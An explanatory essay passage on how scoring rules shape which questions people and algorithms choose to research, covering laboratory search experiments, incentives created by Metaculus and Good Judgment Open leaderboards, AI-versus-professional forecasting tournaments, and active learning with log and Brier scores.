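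Participants may simply have looked at the feature they had learned to rely on. In the first two conditions, the best answer during training depended only on the eye, even with the claw in full view, so a participant could have reached the criterion without learning anything about the claw. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that participants' errors, later interviews and explicit tests in a replication all indicated that people had learned how the features combined.

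The smiling and frowning faces also limit what the experiment can show about scoring rules. This feedback in effect scored participants on correct guesses, and someone working for such a score should maximise probability gain. Participants received course credit and never had to report a probability. Their choices therefore fit the score they were trained on, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen the claw if their pay had depended on the log or Brier score.

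### Probabilities given in words and figures

The last column of the table comes from a different version of the task, in which participants read the probabilities and ranked the features by usefulness. In most cases, the features distinguished two species of invisible alien. Each condition had 43 to 45 participants, including those who had just finished the plankton task with the same probabilities.

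In the first two conditions, most people now preferred the feature with the higher information gain. In the other two, their choices did not differ significantly from chance. A person's choice in one version also did not predict their choice in the other.

How the numbers are presented affects which clues people choose, even when they get no practice. Meder, Crupi and Nelson (2022), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, report that the share of people who search in line with probability gain ranges from about 20% to about 90% across verbal, numerical and graphical formats. They conclude that it makes little sense to judge a theory of search without specifying how people learned the probabilities. Presenting the same problem differently can reverse a person's choice of clue, so that choice is weak evidence of a fixed inner scoring rule.

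### Fitting one measure to many experiments

Crupi and colleagues looked for a measure that would fit both kinds of experiment. They gathered 8 choices from experience-based studies and 13 from studies that used words and figures, and checked which entropies predicted what most participants chose. Applying the four measures above to these choices gives the following counts.

| Score | Correct predictions, experience (of 8) | Correct predictions, words and figures (of 13) |
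|---|---|---|
| Log | 2 | 13 |
| Brier | 3 | 13 |
| Spherical | 3 | 12 |
| Correct guesses only | 8 | 7, and one tie |

These data show a large contrast between the strictly proper rules and the score for correct guesses, but they barely distinguish the three strictly proper rules from each other. Spherical fails to predict one of the verbal choices, by a very small margin. Log differs from Brier in only one case, from an unpublished plankton study in which 14 of 20 people chose the feature that Brier and spherical favour. The log values of the two features were 0.192 and 0.194, so a person following the log score would have had almost no reason to prefer either. The counts also overstate the amount of evidence, because six of the 13 verbal choices come from one ranking of four features.

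Crupi and colleagues also tested many measures beyond these four. Arimoto entropies of moderate or high order best fit the experience-based studies. This family includes Shannon entropy (order 1) and the spherical score's entropy (order 2), and it approaches error entropy as the order grows. At order 10, the expected-score curve bends about 650 times more sharply at a credence of 0.5 than at 0.3. An agent with that score would care mostly about whether its credence was above or below one half, and would have almost no reason to research a question it was already 90% sure about.

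One reason not to simply adopt probability gain comes from a 1988 study by Baron, Beattie and Hershey. People rated medical tests for a patient with three possible diseases, whose probabilities were 64%, 24% and 12%. One test could confirm the most likely disease but could never make another disease more likely than that one. The other test was irrelevant. Both tests have a probability gain of zero because neither could change the diagnosis, but on a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the usefulness of the first at 0.48 and the irrelevant one at 0.09.

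Crupi and colleagues point out that an Arimoto entropy of order 10 fits both findings, because it gives the first test a positive value. However, the test adds only about 0.002 on the matching score, compared with 0.36 for settling the diagnosis. The measure gets the order right but doesn't explain why people thought the test was so much more useful than the irrelevant one.

In the studies that described probabilities in words and numbers, many measures fit people's choices, including Shannon entropy and several that give extra value to reaching certainty or near-certainty. Crupi and colleagues suggest that people who read probabilities may focus on the chance of a conclusive result, unlike people who learn the probabilities through experience.

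### Wason's four cards

Peter Wason's selection task, the best-known experiment on information search, is of limited help in choosing among scoring rules. Participants see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Wason thought the right answer was E and 7, because only these could prove the rule false. In a meta-analysis by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, 89% of people chose the vowel, 62% the even number, 25% the odd number and 16% the consonant.

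Oaksford and Chater argued that these choices make sense for someone trying to reduce uncertainty. In their model, the cards come from a large deck in which vowels and even numbers are both fairly rare. Either every vowel has an even number on its back or letters and numbers are unrelated, and a participant starts with even odds between the two. Suppose, as Crupi and colleagues do, that 22% of letters are vowels and 27% of numbers are even. The value of turning each card is then:

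| Card | Chose it | Log | Brier | Spherical | Correct guesses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 89% | 0.365 | 0.144 | 0.176 | 0.365 |
| Even number | 62% | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.116 | 0.297 |
| Odd number | 25% | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Consonant | 16% | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.103 |

Every column lists the cards in the same order as the human choices. In this model, the vowel card is the most informative in Blackwell's sense and the consonant card is the least informative. Every strictly proper rule with a continuous expected-score curve must therefore rank the vowel card first and the consonant card last.

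The scoring rules can therefore disagree only about the even and odd numbers. Crupi and colleagues found that an entropy which strongly rewards near-certainty ranks the odd number above the even one, because an odd number with a vowel on its back would refute the rule being tested. Log, Brier and spherical all give the even number at least twice the value of the odd one, so the task can't distinguish between them.

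A better test would use two studies that the rules rank differently, such as the three-hypothesis pair described earlier, where log disagrees with Brier and spherical. Crupi and colleagues report no human choices for that pair.

### Games with many possible answers

The Person Game, a popular relative of Twenty Questions, separates log from Brier, at least in theory. The player sees a set of faces and must find the target with as few yes/no questions as possible. If there are 20 faces, a question about a feature that ten of them share is worth 0.693 under log and 0.093 under spherical. A question about a feature that only one face has is worth 0.199 and 0.044, respectively. Under Brier, both questions are worth 0.05, and they are also tied under probability gain.

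People prefer to ask about features that about half the faces share, according to several papers that Crupi and colleagues cite. This preference is consistent with Brier if people plan ahead, although Brier rates an even split and a one-face question equally when the player has only one question. With two questions, starting with an even split improves the expected Brier score by 0.15 in total, while starting with the one-face question improves it by only 0.10, because a "yes" identifies the face and the second question can't improve the score further. We would therefore expect anyone who thinks at least one question ahead to prefer even splits under any of the three rules.

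The same difficulty affects a version of Battleship in which the player uncovers squares to locate three hidden ships, then fills in the rest of the board and earns points for each correct square. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) cites earlier work in which players' choices of square were closer to maximising information gain than to minimising errors in filling in the board. Players make many choices before they fill in the board, so information that wouldn't change their guesses now may still help them choose the next square. This may explain the apparent contradiction with the plankton results, where people ignored information that couldn't improve their guesses.

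Rothe and colleagues then let people ask any question in plain English, such as whether two ships were touching. People asked sensible and varied questions but rarely the best ones. When other participants judged ready-made questions, they strongly preferred the best. Most laboratory tasks supply the options, so they test only how well people judge questions, not how well they come up with them. An agent with ten forecasting questions is also given its topics, but it still has to think of studies that would help answer them.

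In *The Psychology of Human Entropy Intuitions*, Bertram, Schulz and colleagues had participants play a code-breaking game and judge how uncertain different situations were. Many seemed to count the possible outcomes and ignore how likely each one was. This surprised the researchers, because people in classification tasks had seemed very sensitive to the probability of the most likely answer. Someone who chose research topics by counting outcomes would favour questions with many possible answers, even if one answer was almost certain. Participants didn't choose among topics in the game, so this remains a guess.

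### Paying for answers

The most direct test would be to pay some people by the log score and others by the Brier or spherical score, give them all the same questions and limited time, and record which questions they researched. None of the experiments described here did this. The closest is probably a pair of experiments in which the payment for a correct guess depended on the category.

Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, used plankton again but chose probabilities that made both features necessary during training, which removes the earlier worry about participants who had learned only one. In the first experiment, 80 of 91 volunteers learned to classify the specimens, with smiling and frowning faces as feedback. They then made ten paid guesses, uncovering one feature each time. Half earned €2 for every correct guess. The rest earned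 €2 for one species and €1 or €0.20 for the other, depending on the condition.

If species X pays twice as much as species Y, a participant should guess X whenever its probability is above one third, rather than one half as under equal pay. Checking the eye moved the probability of X from 0.44 to about 0.60 or 0.33, so it hardly ever gave a useful reason to switch. Checking the claw moved it to 0.50 or zero, and zero was a reason to switch to Y. The eye was therefore the better choice under equal pay and the claw under unequal pay.

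The participants didn't respond to the difference in pay: 69% preferred the eye under equal pay and 74% under unequal pay. Their later estimates of the probabilities were good, so misjudging the probabilities doesn't explain the mistake. But little money was at stake. Always choosing the eye under unequal pay reduced expected earnings over the ten guesses by about €1.20 in one condition and about €0.55 in the other.

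In the second experiment, Meder and Nelson introduced the unequal rewards during training, as points. Learning became harder, and only 43 of 80 people reached the criterion. All 20 who then received unequal pay preferred the claw. But so did 21 of the 23 who received equal pay, even though the claw was now worse for both their accuracy and their earnings. Choosing it cost them an expected €1.50 or €3.60 over ten guesses, depending on the condition.

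This second result fits the idea that people learn which feature is useful under the rewards they train with, and keep using it after the rewards change. A general desire to be accurate would be a hard way to explain it. If people do learn this way, a principal who announces a new scoring rule to experienced forecasters might see little change in what they research, at least until they have had feedback under the new rule. When Meder and Nelson gave the probabilities in words and figures instead, people showed no consistent preference for either feature under equal or unequal pay.

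Experiments on paid forecasts also give reasons to doubt that people use a formula to calculate the value of research. In *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), participants in a forecasting game chose how much costly evidence to gather, and their earnings depended on their score. Their choices differed significantly from the theoretical predictions. The researchers found no sign that participants misunderstood the task, which suggests that either the theory is wrong about what people want from evidence or people have trouble acting on it.

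People may not need to be paid by score to make an effort. Experimenters have found that participants paid a flat fee can put in substantial effort and judge well, much like those paid by a quadratic score. This fits the theory described earlier, in which the Brier score gave student graders weak incentives, though judging evidence already in hand is different from deciding to look for more.

Burdea, Daniel Banko-Ferran and Jonathan Woon compared several paid methods of eliciting probabilities online with simply asking people. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, the theoretical advantages of the paid methods didn't always lead to better data. Less-educated participants were more accurate under the complex incentives. The researchers think the quality of reports may depend less on whether a rule formally rewards honesty than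 on how hard the task is to understand and how much the payment makes people think.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a payment method in which a participant's score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, which should keep even a risk-averse person honest. Yet people who received information about the incentives reported their beliefs less truthfully than people who didn't, and their errors tended towards the middle of the scale. When Danz and colleagues asked people simply to choose among the available payments, most didn't pick the one that theory says is best. Choosing which question to research under such a rule is harder, because it requires comparing the payments a person would choose after each possible finding.

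## Which questions forecasters answer on public platforms

Thousands of people already choose which questions to answer on public forecasting platforms, from long lists covering elections, wars and technology. They give probabilities and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Metaculus uses versions of the log score, and Good Judgment Open uses versions of the Brier score. Each platform also combines a forecaster's scores on separate questions into a total or a rank, and the method it uses can affect her choice of questions more than the scoring rule itself does.

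### Four ways of adding up scores

Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.85 so far. Four more questions are open, and she can see the crowd's forecast on each.

| Question | Her credence in yes | Crowd's forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected gain over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 97% | 0.971 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 75% | 0.910 | 0.023 |
| C | 60% | 35% | 0.760 | 0.063 |
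| D | 20% | 20% | 0.840 | 0 |

The last column is a *relative score*, which is her score minus a benchmark's score on the same question. Under the Brier score, she expects to gain the squared difference between her credence and the crowd's forecast.

If the platform ranks people by their average Brier score, she should answer A and B but skip C and D, because answering those two would probably lower her average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove the general result. If her average is 0.85, she should skip every question on which her credence is between about 18% and 82%, even if she knows the exact probability. Any answer between about 39% and 61% would lower her average regardless of the outcome.

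If the platform adds up Brier scores and gives nothing for a skipped question, she should answer all four. If it adds up gains over the crowd, she should answer B and C, while A and D make no difference. C would hurt her average most.

Now suppose that only first place wins a prize. The leader is 0.6 points ahead of her in summed gains and will copy the crowd from now on. She has time for one more question, and no honest answer can close the gap. Her best chance is to answer D and report more than 80%. If the answer is yes, which she thinks has a 20% chance, she gains more than 0.6 points and wins. Her expected score no longer matters to her, so she is willing to report 90% on D even though that report has an expected Brier score of only 0.35, compared with 0.84 for an honest one.

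A web page called *Forecasting rules and their flaws* lists similar incentives, and says that summing log scores encourages people to answer as many questions as possible. Whether it does depends on where the score's zero point is set. The plain log score is never above zero, so a forecaster who gets zero for skipping would maximise her sum by answering nothing. Adding a large enough constant to the score for each answer reverses this without changing the probabilities she should report.

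### Entering a question and working on it

Once she has entered a question, neither such a constant nor a benchmark she can't change affects how much research is worth. Suppose a study would move her credence on C from 60% to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. Her expected Brier score would rise from 0.76 to 0.80, and her expected gain over the crowd from 0.0625 to 0.1025. Both increases are 0.04 because the study doesn't change the score she expects the crowd to get. If she had to answer all four questions, she should ignore the crowd when dividing her research among them.

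Ranking by average score also changes the value of research when a forecaster can do it before deciding whether to answer. On an even-odds question, a study that moves her to 70% or 30% is worth 0.04 if she must answer. If she can skip the question and her average is 0.85, the study is worth nothing, because she would still skip. A study that settled the question would be worth 0.15 to her, rather than the 0.25 it would be worth if she had to answer. Ranking by average therefore discourages her from researching open questions as well as from answering them.

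A forecaster who is scored against the crowd can also change the crowd's forecast. If other people copy her forecast, her research improves their scores too, and she loses part of her lead. Sempere and Lawsen argue that relative scores therefore discourage people from sharing what they know. Nine of the ten leading Metaculus forecasters at the time had commented on no more than 21% of the questions they answered. Nobody knows how often they would have commented under another rule, though one of the top ten said they commented less because of the scoring.

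### The dispute over Metaculus points

In March 2021, people argued publicly about the distinction between entering a question and working on it. At the time, Metaculus ranked people by points, which roughly combined a score against a fixed baseline with a score against other forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus scoring rule controversy* (2021), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered using Metaculus forecasts in a weekly coronavirus roundup but disliked the scoring, and Ross Rheingans-Yoo wrote about the problem.

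Everyone agreed that the rule was proper, but critics objected that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to answer and how hard to work. On many questions, a forecaster would gain points even if she was as wrong as possible. Someone who entered random numbers on a thousand questions, spending one second on each, would earn more than someone who spent an hour researching one question well.

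A guaranteed gain for entering a question affects whether research is worth the time, because forecasters could spend that time entering new questions instead. The gain is a constant, so it doesn't lower the value of research on any particular question. Suppose entering a question takes a minute and earns at least 5 points. An hour of entering questions then earns at least 300 points, and an hour of research on a single question would have to add that much to be worthwhile.

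Copying the crowd was a better strategy than entering random numbers. One of Lawsen and Sempere, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by entering the community median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community's forecast. They don't consider all such behaviour harmful, because new users who start from the median and adjust it slightly may improve the crowd's forecast, and they get a lot of practice.

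*Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023) explains why Metaculus replaced points with two simpler scores in November 2023. The Baseline score rescales the log score so that giving every answer the same probability earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. On a yes/no question, a forecast of 80% earns +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. A forecaster who picks probabilities uniformly at random now loses about 44 points per question on average.

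The *Peer score* is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question. It replaced a score that compared each forecaster with the community's forecast. Metaculus explained that the community's forecast is so hard to beat that most people had negative scores, which demoralised many of them and discouraged them from entering tournaments.

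As a side effect of this change, copying the community's forecast usually scores above zero, whereas under the old comparison it scored exactly zero. Sempere and Lawsen's proof for the Brier score shows why. If two people forecast 60% and 80%, their scores average 0.90 if the answer is yes and 0.50 if it is no. Someone who enters the mean, 70%, scores 0.91 or 0.51, which is 0.01 above their average either way. The gain equals the variance of the others' forecasts, so copying gains the most on questions where people disagree most. To limit copying, Metaculus hides the community's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

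Metaculus kept the log score throughout the reforms because it wanted a score sensitive to forecasts below 10% and above 90%. The reforms therefore changed the incentive to enter questions much more than they changed the curve that determines the value of research.

### How the platforms count skipped questions and late entries

Metaculus' rules differ between its leaderboards, and its *Scores FAQ* and *Medals FAQ* give the current versions. Good Judgment Open grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The platform reports forecasters' average Brier scores and their accuracy relative to other forecasters.

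| Ranking or score | How scores combine | Skipped question | Time before a first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Baseline | Sum | Adds 0 | Scores 0 |
| Metaculus, Peer | Sum divided by coverage, or by 30 if coverage is lower | Adds 0 to both sum and coverage | Adds 0 to both sum and coverage |
| Metaculus, tournaments | Sum of Peer scores | Adds 0 | Scores 0 |
| Good Judgment Open, Brier | Average over days with a forecast | No effect | No effect |
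| Good Judgment Open, relative | Gap from other forecasters, weighted by participation | No effect | Reduces the weight |

A forecaster's *coverage* of a question is the share of the question's lifetime during which she had a forecast standing, and her total coverage is the sum of these shares. On both platforms, a forecast stands until she changes it. Suppose a forecast would earn her 20 points on Metaculus if it stood for a question's full lifetime. If she enters halfway through with the same advantage, she earns 10. The Peer leaderboard divides those points by her coverage of one half, so her average stays at 20.

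On its Peer leaderboard, Metaculus divides a forecaster's total score by 30 until her coverage reaches 30, so any question with a positive expected Peer score is worth entering. After that, the leaderboard uses her average score, so another question helps only if she expects to beat that average on it.

Metaculus arrived at this rule by testing others on past forecasts. When it ranked people by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40, and when it changed the minimum, the winners were again people just above it. Forecasters hadn't been aiming for these minimums, because Metaculus applied them only afterwards. Averages over fewer questions vary more, so the highest averages tend to belong to people who answered few. Metaculus first solved this by treating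 everyone with fewer than 40 questions as if they had answered 40 and scored 0 on the missing ones. In 2024 it switched from counting questions to counting coverage and lowered the number to 30. It had acknowledged that people who cared only about their Peer average might avoid some questions, and had considered letting them declare in advance which questions should count.

The two Metaculus scores are both versions of the log score, but they also treat questions with many answers differently. Moving from equal probabilities to certainty earns 100 Baseline points, whether a question has two possible answers or eight. Under a plain log score, settling an eight-answer question is worth three times as much as settling a two-answer one, and the Peer score keeps this ratio. A forecaster pursuing Baseline points therefore has less reason to research a multiple-choice question than one pursuing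 Peer points.

In Metaculus tournaments, each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of her summed Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus intends the square to encourage people to answer every question and to start early. Squaring also rewards risk, because a forecaster who is equally likely to finish with 0 or 200 expects about twice as much money as one who is certain to finish with 100. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper when there are many independent questions, presumably because no single answer can then change the total much.

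The prize formula it replaced in March 2024 had a more serious flaw. It multiplied a forecaster's coverage by the exponential of her summed relative log score. Because the exponential undoes the logarithm, a forecaster with a small share of the prizes could increase her expected winnings by feigning certainty, as she could under the linear score.

### Early endings and top places

Weighting by participation can also make a proper score improper. According to Sempere and Lawsen, Good Judgment Open scores a question that ends early as if it had always been due to end then. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as no after a year. The first two weeks count for the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't, so a high early forecast that turns out wrong does little harm to the score. A forecaster who believes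 the chance is 10% gets her best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks and 0% afterwards.

For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster does best by reporting 99.86%. They got this figure by entering 1 instead of 0.01 into their formula. The correct figure is about 88%, which still leaves a very large incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus avoids this incentive by scoring 0 for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, and including that time in the average.

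Such a rule could affect which questions people answer as well as what they report, because forecasters gain the most from exaggerating on questions that can end early only with a yes. One example from Sempere and Lawsen is a question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister. The crowd's early forecasts on it look too high, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone exaggerated on purpose. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* criticizes the platform's accuracy score for taking too little account of when people made their forecasts.

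Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament under Metaculus's rule for numerical questions to measure the effect of prizes for top places. A forecaster who knew the true distribution behind every question competed against 30 others. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% that chance would give each of 31 players. Distorting her forecast on one question raised her chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These figures probably overstate the benefit a little, because they are the best results among many simulated distortions. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much smaller in tournaments with about ten or more questions.

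Rank matters to forecasters even without prize money, because Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gives medals to the top 5% of each leaderboard. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns of "strategic overconfidence" when Good Judgment Open reports results for single questions or small sets of questions.

### What forecasters choose

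Few people answer most of the questions in a tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 51 of 551 entrants in the Metaculus Cup answered more than 75% of the questions in summer 2025, 42 of 539 did in fall 2025, and 54 of 1,130 did in spring 2026.

The same analysis reports that the best-placed of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd overall in these seasons, and had the same ranks among the people who answered more than 75% of the questions. Everyone who finished above it must therefore have belonged to that small group. This is partly because scores are summed, so a person who answers half the questions has to do twice as well on each for the same total. It also means we can't tell from the leaderboard whether the many people who answered a few questions chose them well.

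Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, added people's choices of questions to a statistical model of their forecasts. They found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad ones, and that the choices helped measure ability beyond what the forecasts showed. The direction of causation is unclear. Practice may improve people's forecasts, enthusiasts may both answer more questions and work harder, or people who start badly may lose interest.

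Questions also differ in difficulty, which can affect forecasters' scores. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) estimated forecasters' skill from the first three years of the Good Judgment Project, using a model that accounts for differences between questions. These estimates predicted forecasters' Brier scores and activity in the fourth year better than their earlier Brier scores did. One would expect this if the raw scores partly reflected which questions people had answered.

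How often people return to a question is an imperfect measure of effort for a similar reason. When a platform carries forecasts forward, someone who updates every day will usually outscore an equally skilled person who forecasts once, because she has seen later news. Time spent deliberating is a more direct measure. It correlated with accuracy, as intelligence did, but neither was the dominant factor, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. These correlations are averages over people, so they don't show whether anyone spent the time on the questions where it helped most.

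The evidence on closing dates is mostly anecdotal. CSET-Foretell, a platform for questions about technology and security, asked whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law within four years. A forecaster in the top 1% commented that a yes would earn a lot of points, but a no would probably take five years to resolve, by which time the forecaster expected not to care. A distant deadline can evidently change a person's incentives even when the scoring rule treats all closing dates alike. It is even less clear how forecasters' choices vary by topic.

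### Did superforecasters choose easier questions?

Participants in the original Good Judgment Project report that anyone who skipped a question received the median score of the group members who had answered it. Choosing an easy question offered little advantage under this rule, because the median score on it was good too. The best choices were questions on which a forecaster expected to beat the median, however hard they were. This makes it less plausible that superforecasters learned to improve their scores by choosing easier questions, as some online discussions claim.

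Sempere and Lawsen quote related advice from Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, to focus on questions where hard work is likely to pay off. That could equally mean avoiding hopeless questions or trivial ones. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event won't happen. She gains only 0.0025 over the crowd, while Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters average at least ten times that. If she is ranked by her average gain, she should skip this easy question.

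An average Brier score, such as the one on Good Judgment Open profiles, favours easy questions, so some forecasters there may have learned to choose them. But showing that superforecasters as a group learned to do this would require data on the difficulty of the questions they chose over time, which neither supporters nor critics of the claim have produced. The finding that good forecasters select more questions doesn't settle this, because they could still be avoiding the hardest ones.

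### Rankings under different rules

Even when people have answered the same questions, the shape of the scoring rule can change who ranks highest. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, used forecasts from ACES, a website where members of the public predicted world events. It had over 1,000 forecasters and over 200 questions, but forecasters chose which questions to answer, and their choices overlapped so little that the study could compare only ten of them on 21 shared yes/no questions.

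The rankings under log and Brier had a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The forecaster whose rank changed most came third under Brier and last under log, because they had often reported extreme probabilities and were sometimes wrong. Without this forecaster, the correlation rises to 0.38. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Earlier studies found that the common rules rank people similarly on average, although Bickel noted that individuals could move many places.

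Merkle and Steyvers then compared 624 people with the average forecast on the questions each person had chosen to answer. The average beat 519 of them under Brier, and the proportion was similar under log. Under another strictly proper rule, which gives most weight to low decision thresholds, the average beat only 333. The average forecast tended to do well when nothing changed and badly when something did, and this rule penalises a low forecast heavily when the event happens.

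If different people win medals under log and Brier scoring, the choice of rule may indirectly affect a platform's research effort by encouraging different habits. But Merkle and Steyvers applied all the rules to the same finished forecasts, so their results don't show whether forecasters would have studied different questions under another rule.

### A tournament without a choice of questions

FutureEval, a Metaculus series that compares AI bots with professional forecasters, leaves forecasters almost no choice of questions. In spring 2026 the bots and ten professionals had 99 scored questions in common. Seven of the professionals answered all 99, and the other three answered at least 96. Metaculus scored only the forecast standing at one moment, so entering early brought no benefit. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

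The bots had more freedom in practice, since some missed many questions. Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions, and its average Peer score of 23.2 would have ranked it fifth among all the professionals and bots, but it ranked fifteenth by summed score. In the larger bot tournament, two other bots with top-five averages ranked 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks by the sum partly because a high average on only some of the questions may be luck.

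As teams, the professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 1.25-point gap was not statistically significant. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points by summer, which was also not significant.

The spring results also show how much letting forecasters choose their questions could distort such a comparison. The bot team trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions but led by 3.5 on numerical ones. If it had answered only the numerical questions, it would have come out ahead with the same forecasts. There were only 21 numerical questions, so the bots' lead on them may not last.

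When the list of questions is fixed, participants no longer choose which questions to enter, but they can still choose how much to research each one. FutureEval's published results compare forecasts but not the hours or computing time spent on them. All its participants were also scored with versions of the log score, so the results can't show whether a Brier score would have led them to spend less time on near-certain questions.

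### What observation can't separate

Comparing Metaculus, which uses the log rule, with Good Judgment Open, which uses Brier, would not isolate the effect of the scoring rule. The platforms also differ in their benchmarks, treatment of late entries, prizes, topics and users. If Metaculus users worked harder on near-certain questions, that would fit the theory, but any of these other differences could produce the same pattern.

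Comparing Metaculus before and after its reforms would remove some of these differences, but Metaculus used the log score in both periods, so the comparison could show only the effect of the other changes. No platform is known to have changed only the curve of its score. Even if one had, its forecast records would omit much of the research forecasters do, because someone who spends three hours on a question and decides to keep her probability may leave the same record as someone who never returned to it.

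## Experiments with algorithms that choose their own questions

Forecasting platforms don't record most of the research behind a forecast, but a program can log every study it considered and the value it calculated for each. Researchers have tested such programs mainly in *active learning*, where a program learning to classify texts or images chooses which examples a person should label. Labeling takes experts' time, so the program has to be selective, much like an agent with time for only three questions out of ten.

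### The loop

Suppose a program sorts news articles by topic. It has a few labelled articles, a large pool of unlabelled ones and a budget for 500 more labels. One way to spend the budget is to repeat these steps:

1. The program predicts the topic of each article in the pool. It averages the predictions of several models, and their disagreements serve as a measure of what it doesn't know.
2. It picks a candidate article and imagines each label a person might give it. The probability of each label is the program's current prediction.
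3. For each imagined label, it updates its predictions about other articles.
4. It works out its expected score on those articles after each update, averages over the imagined labels, and subtracts its current expected score.
5. Once it has done this for every candidate, it requests the label with the highest expected gain, retrains its models on the real label and starts again.

Step 4 applies the formula for the value of a study, treating a label as the study. The formula can use the expected-score curve of any strictly proper scoring rule.

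In a small example, two models have equal weight. Model A gives the candidate article a 90% chance of being about sport, and model B gives it 30%. For a second article, the figures are 80% and 20%. The program's predictions are the averages, 60% and 50%. If the candidate is about sport, Bayes' theorem raises A's weight to 75%, and the prediction for the second article rises to 65%. If it isn't, A's weight falls to 12.5% and the prediction falls to 27.5%. For the second article alone, the expected gain from learning the candidate's label is 0.069 under log, 0.034 under Brier and 0.046 under spherical. The program adds up these gains over a sample of articles.

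Changing the models' weights is a shortcut that avoids retraining them. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) explain in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* that a 2001 method by Roy and McCallum retrained the model for every possible label of every candidate. With 120,000 articles and four topics, that method would need 480,000 rounds of training to choose one article to label.

### Log against Brier

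Tan, Du and Buntine built log and Brier versions of this loop in *Diversity Enhanced Active Learning with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2021). They tested both on news articles, sentences from medical abstracts and two sets of film reviews, where each text had two to five possible labels. The classifier was an ensemble of five copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, and it started with 26 labelled texts. Each method ran five times on each dataset.

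The competing methods included choosing texts at random and choosing the text with the most uncertain label. BALD chose the text whose label would reveal most about the models' parameters, MOCU and WMOCU chose texts to reduce classification errors, and BADGE and ALPS chose varied batches of texts.

When the program requested one label at a time on SST-5, the harder set of film reviews, the log version, the Brier version and WMOCU beat the rest. The Brier version had the best F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. When the program requested labels in batches, log and Brier ranked above every competitor across the four datasets. The extra calculation added little time. With 100,000 unlabelled texts, a round of choosing took about 654 seconds under either rule, compared with 649 seconds for the method that picked the most uncertain texts.

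Tan and colleagues found that requesting labels for batches of five or ten varied texts worked better than requesting one label at a time. This surprised them, because a program that requests single labels can use each one to choose the next. They concluded that looking only one label ahead is greedy and can miss the best sequence. The earlier example of two committee members' votes is an extreme case of this problem, because neither vote is useful without the other.

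The difference between log and Brier was small. In a follow-up, Tan, Du and Buntine (2023), in *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning*, report F1 scores on SST-5 after 500 labels of 0.385 for Brier and 0.384 for log. With ensembles of 40 models, they were 0.403 and 0.402. The follow-up also found that both versions beat their competitors on two image datasets, and that the Brier version produced the best-calibrated text classifiers. (A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct.)

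F1 and accuracy are a weak test of whether the rule for choosing examples should match the rule for scoring predictions, because they depend on which label the classifier ranks first. The Brier version gives less weight than the log version to very unlikely labels, and those seldom affect which label comes first.

### Matching the choice to the final score

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) give more direct evidence in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*. They chose images using measures based on the log score, the Brier score and 0-1 loss, then counted classification errors on new images. The measure based on 0-1 loss led to the fewest errors on handwritten digits, clothing and several kinds of medical image.

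This doesn't contradict the earlier result, in which log and Brier beat methods that aimed to reduce errors, because the two sets of experiments calculated different things. MOCU estimates how many errors one more label would prevent. A single label often changes no classification, so the estimate can be zero for every candidate, which gives the program no basis for choosing between them. WMOCU adds a weighting to avoid this. Hofman and colleagues instead measured how much the models currently disagreed about the most likely label. This disagreement can be large even when no single label would settle it.

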